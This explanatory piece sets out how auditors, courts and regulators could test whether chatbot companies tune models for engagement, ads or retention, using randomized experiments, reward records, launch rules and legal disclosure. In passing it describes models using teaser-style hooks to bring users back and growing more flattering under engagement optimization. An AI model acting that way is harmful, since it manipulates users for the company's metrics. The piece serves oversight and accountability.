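Free users can turn off ads, so a tester can check whether ads change the chatbot's answers. The tester opens a set of free accounts, turns ads off on a random half, and asks both halves the same shopping questions in the same week. If answers without ads name the advertised brand 30% of the time, 1,000 questions per half would usually be enough to detect a rise to 36% with ads on. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be less reliable because the plans may use different models. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, OpenAI gave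 it to eligible paid plans but not to Free or Go users.

This experiment would detect an instruction to favor sponsors that applies only where ads appear. It would not detect a model that OpenAI had chosen because it earned more from ads, because both halves would be talking to that model.

To test whether buying ads gets a brand mentioned more often, a tester has to follow brands over time. Suppose an advertiser appears in 30% of relevant answers before its campaign and 36% afterward, while similar brands that don't advertise rise from 30% to 34%. The advertiser gained two points more than the others. With 1,000 answers for each of the four figures, the margin of error is about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 8,400 answers for each figure. Even a clear gain might not come from the ads, because a company that buys ads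 in ChatGPT probably promotes itself elsewhere too, and the chatbot may be drawing on that material from the web.

### Records that would show the cause

On March 16, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing," such as "You'll never believe…" Tansy's invented teaser version used similar hooks to bring users back. Outsiders could have confirmed that these phrases became rarer by counting them before and after the update, but they could not have found out why the model used them. A reward might have favored them, users might have preferred a candidate model that used them, or the model might have copied them from earlier conversations. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated the same model to remove "unnecessary dead ends" from conversations, and that change may or may not be connected to the teasers.

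Internal records would distinguish these explanations:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every reward signal, its weight and the prompts it scored | Whether user reactions or predicted return visits influenced answers |
| A/B results for all candidates, including rejected ones | Whether the company kept choosing the version with the highest use |
| Launch rules, approvals and overrides | Whether the baseline was fixed or rising, and who overruled a failed check |
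| Requests from product managers to the training team | Whether a fall in retention led to a request for, say, a warmer tone |

The prompts matter as much as the reward weights, because even a lightly weighted reward can determine every answer in its own set of prompts, as the reward for hearts did at Meta.

An auditor can test whether a company selects models for retention using relatively few launches. Suppose Tansy's managers chose among five candidates at each of twelve launches. If retention had no bearing on their choices, they would pick the candidate with the highest retention 2.4 times on average, and the chance that they would pick it six or more times would be about 2%. Six such picks would still not prove that the managers chose for retention, because users may return more often to the model that helps them most. The auditor should look at the launches in which one candidate led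 on retention and another on helpfulness, and see which the managers picked.

Public notes contain some of this information. OpenAI disclosed that it rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, within a week of release, after automated monitoring found more flagged content. It also shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time in January 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster answers. These notes cover changes that reached users, so they leave out most of what an auditor would want, especially the candidates the company rejected.

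### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators can demand such records. The state attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 asked for material on engagement, retention and sycophancy, similar to the records listed above. Florida would need internal evidence of this kind to prove the allegation in its complaint that OpenAI built the product to raise engagement.

Court records aren't always public. OpenAI filed Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, and a company would have at least as strong a reason to ask a court to seal its reward weights.

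In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It cannot publish trade secrets it obtains this way, so a public report could describe common practices without revealing any company's weights.

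The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the disclosure needed to test these commitments. Developers of general-purpose models must document their training, including what they designed the model to optimize for, and give regulators this documentation on request, but they don't have to publish it. A company could also truthfully report that it optimizes for helpfulness and safety while using retention to choose among candidate models, unless the regulator also asks how it decides which models to launch.

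### Why companies keep the recipe private

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation." The Spec leaves out the exact training recipe because the recipe may change while the intended behavior stays the same. That is sensible for a guide to behavior, but the Spec also includes a promise about what OpenAI optimizes for, and nobody can check that promise without knowing something about how OpenAI trains its models.

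Competition is the more obvious reason not to publish reward weights. OpenAI cites it in the Model Spec as one reason for hiding its models' private reasoning, and a list of reward weights would be at least as useful to a rival. OpenAI also argues that publishing the intended behavior helps people tell whether something a model does is a bug or a feature. That is true, but it doesn't help them judge whether the company's launch rules will produce the same bug again.

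According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who resigned over ads, noted that OpenAI denies optimizing for user activity solely to generate advertising revenue. She added that press reports suggest it already optimizes for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. A company can keep a promise about its motive and still optimize for user activity for another reason, such as subscriptions.

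Engineers at Meta and Cursor have published more about their rewards than OpenAI has, and both companies still compete. Without revealing its model weights, OpenAI could list the user signals it trains on and state whether each launch rule compares a new version with a fixed level or with the previous version. An auditor given confidential access to the weights and A/B results could then confirm that the list was complete.
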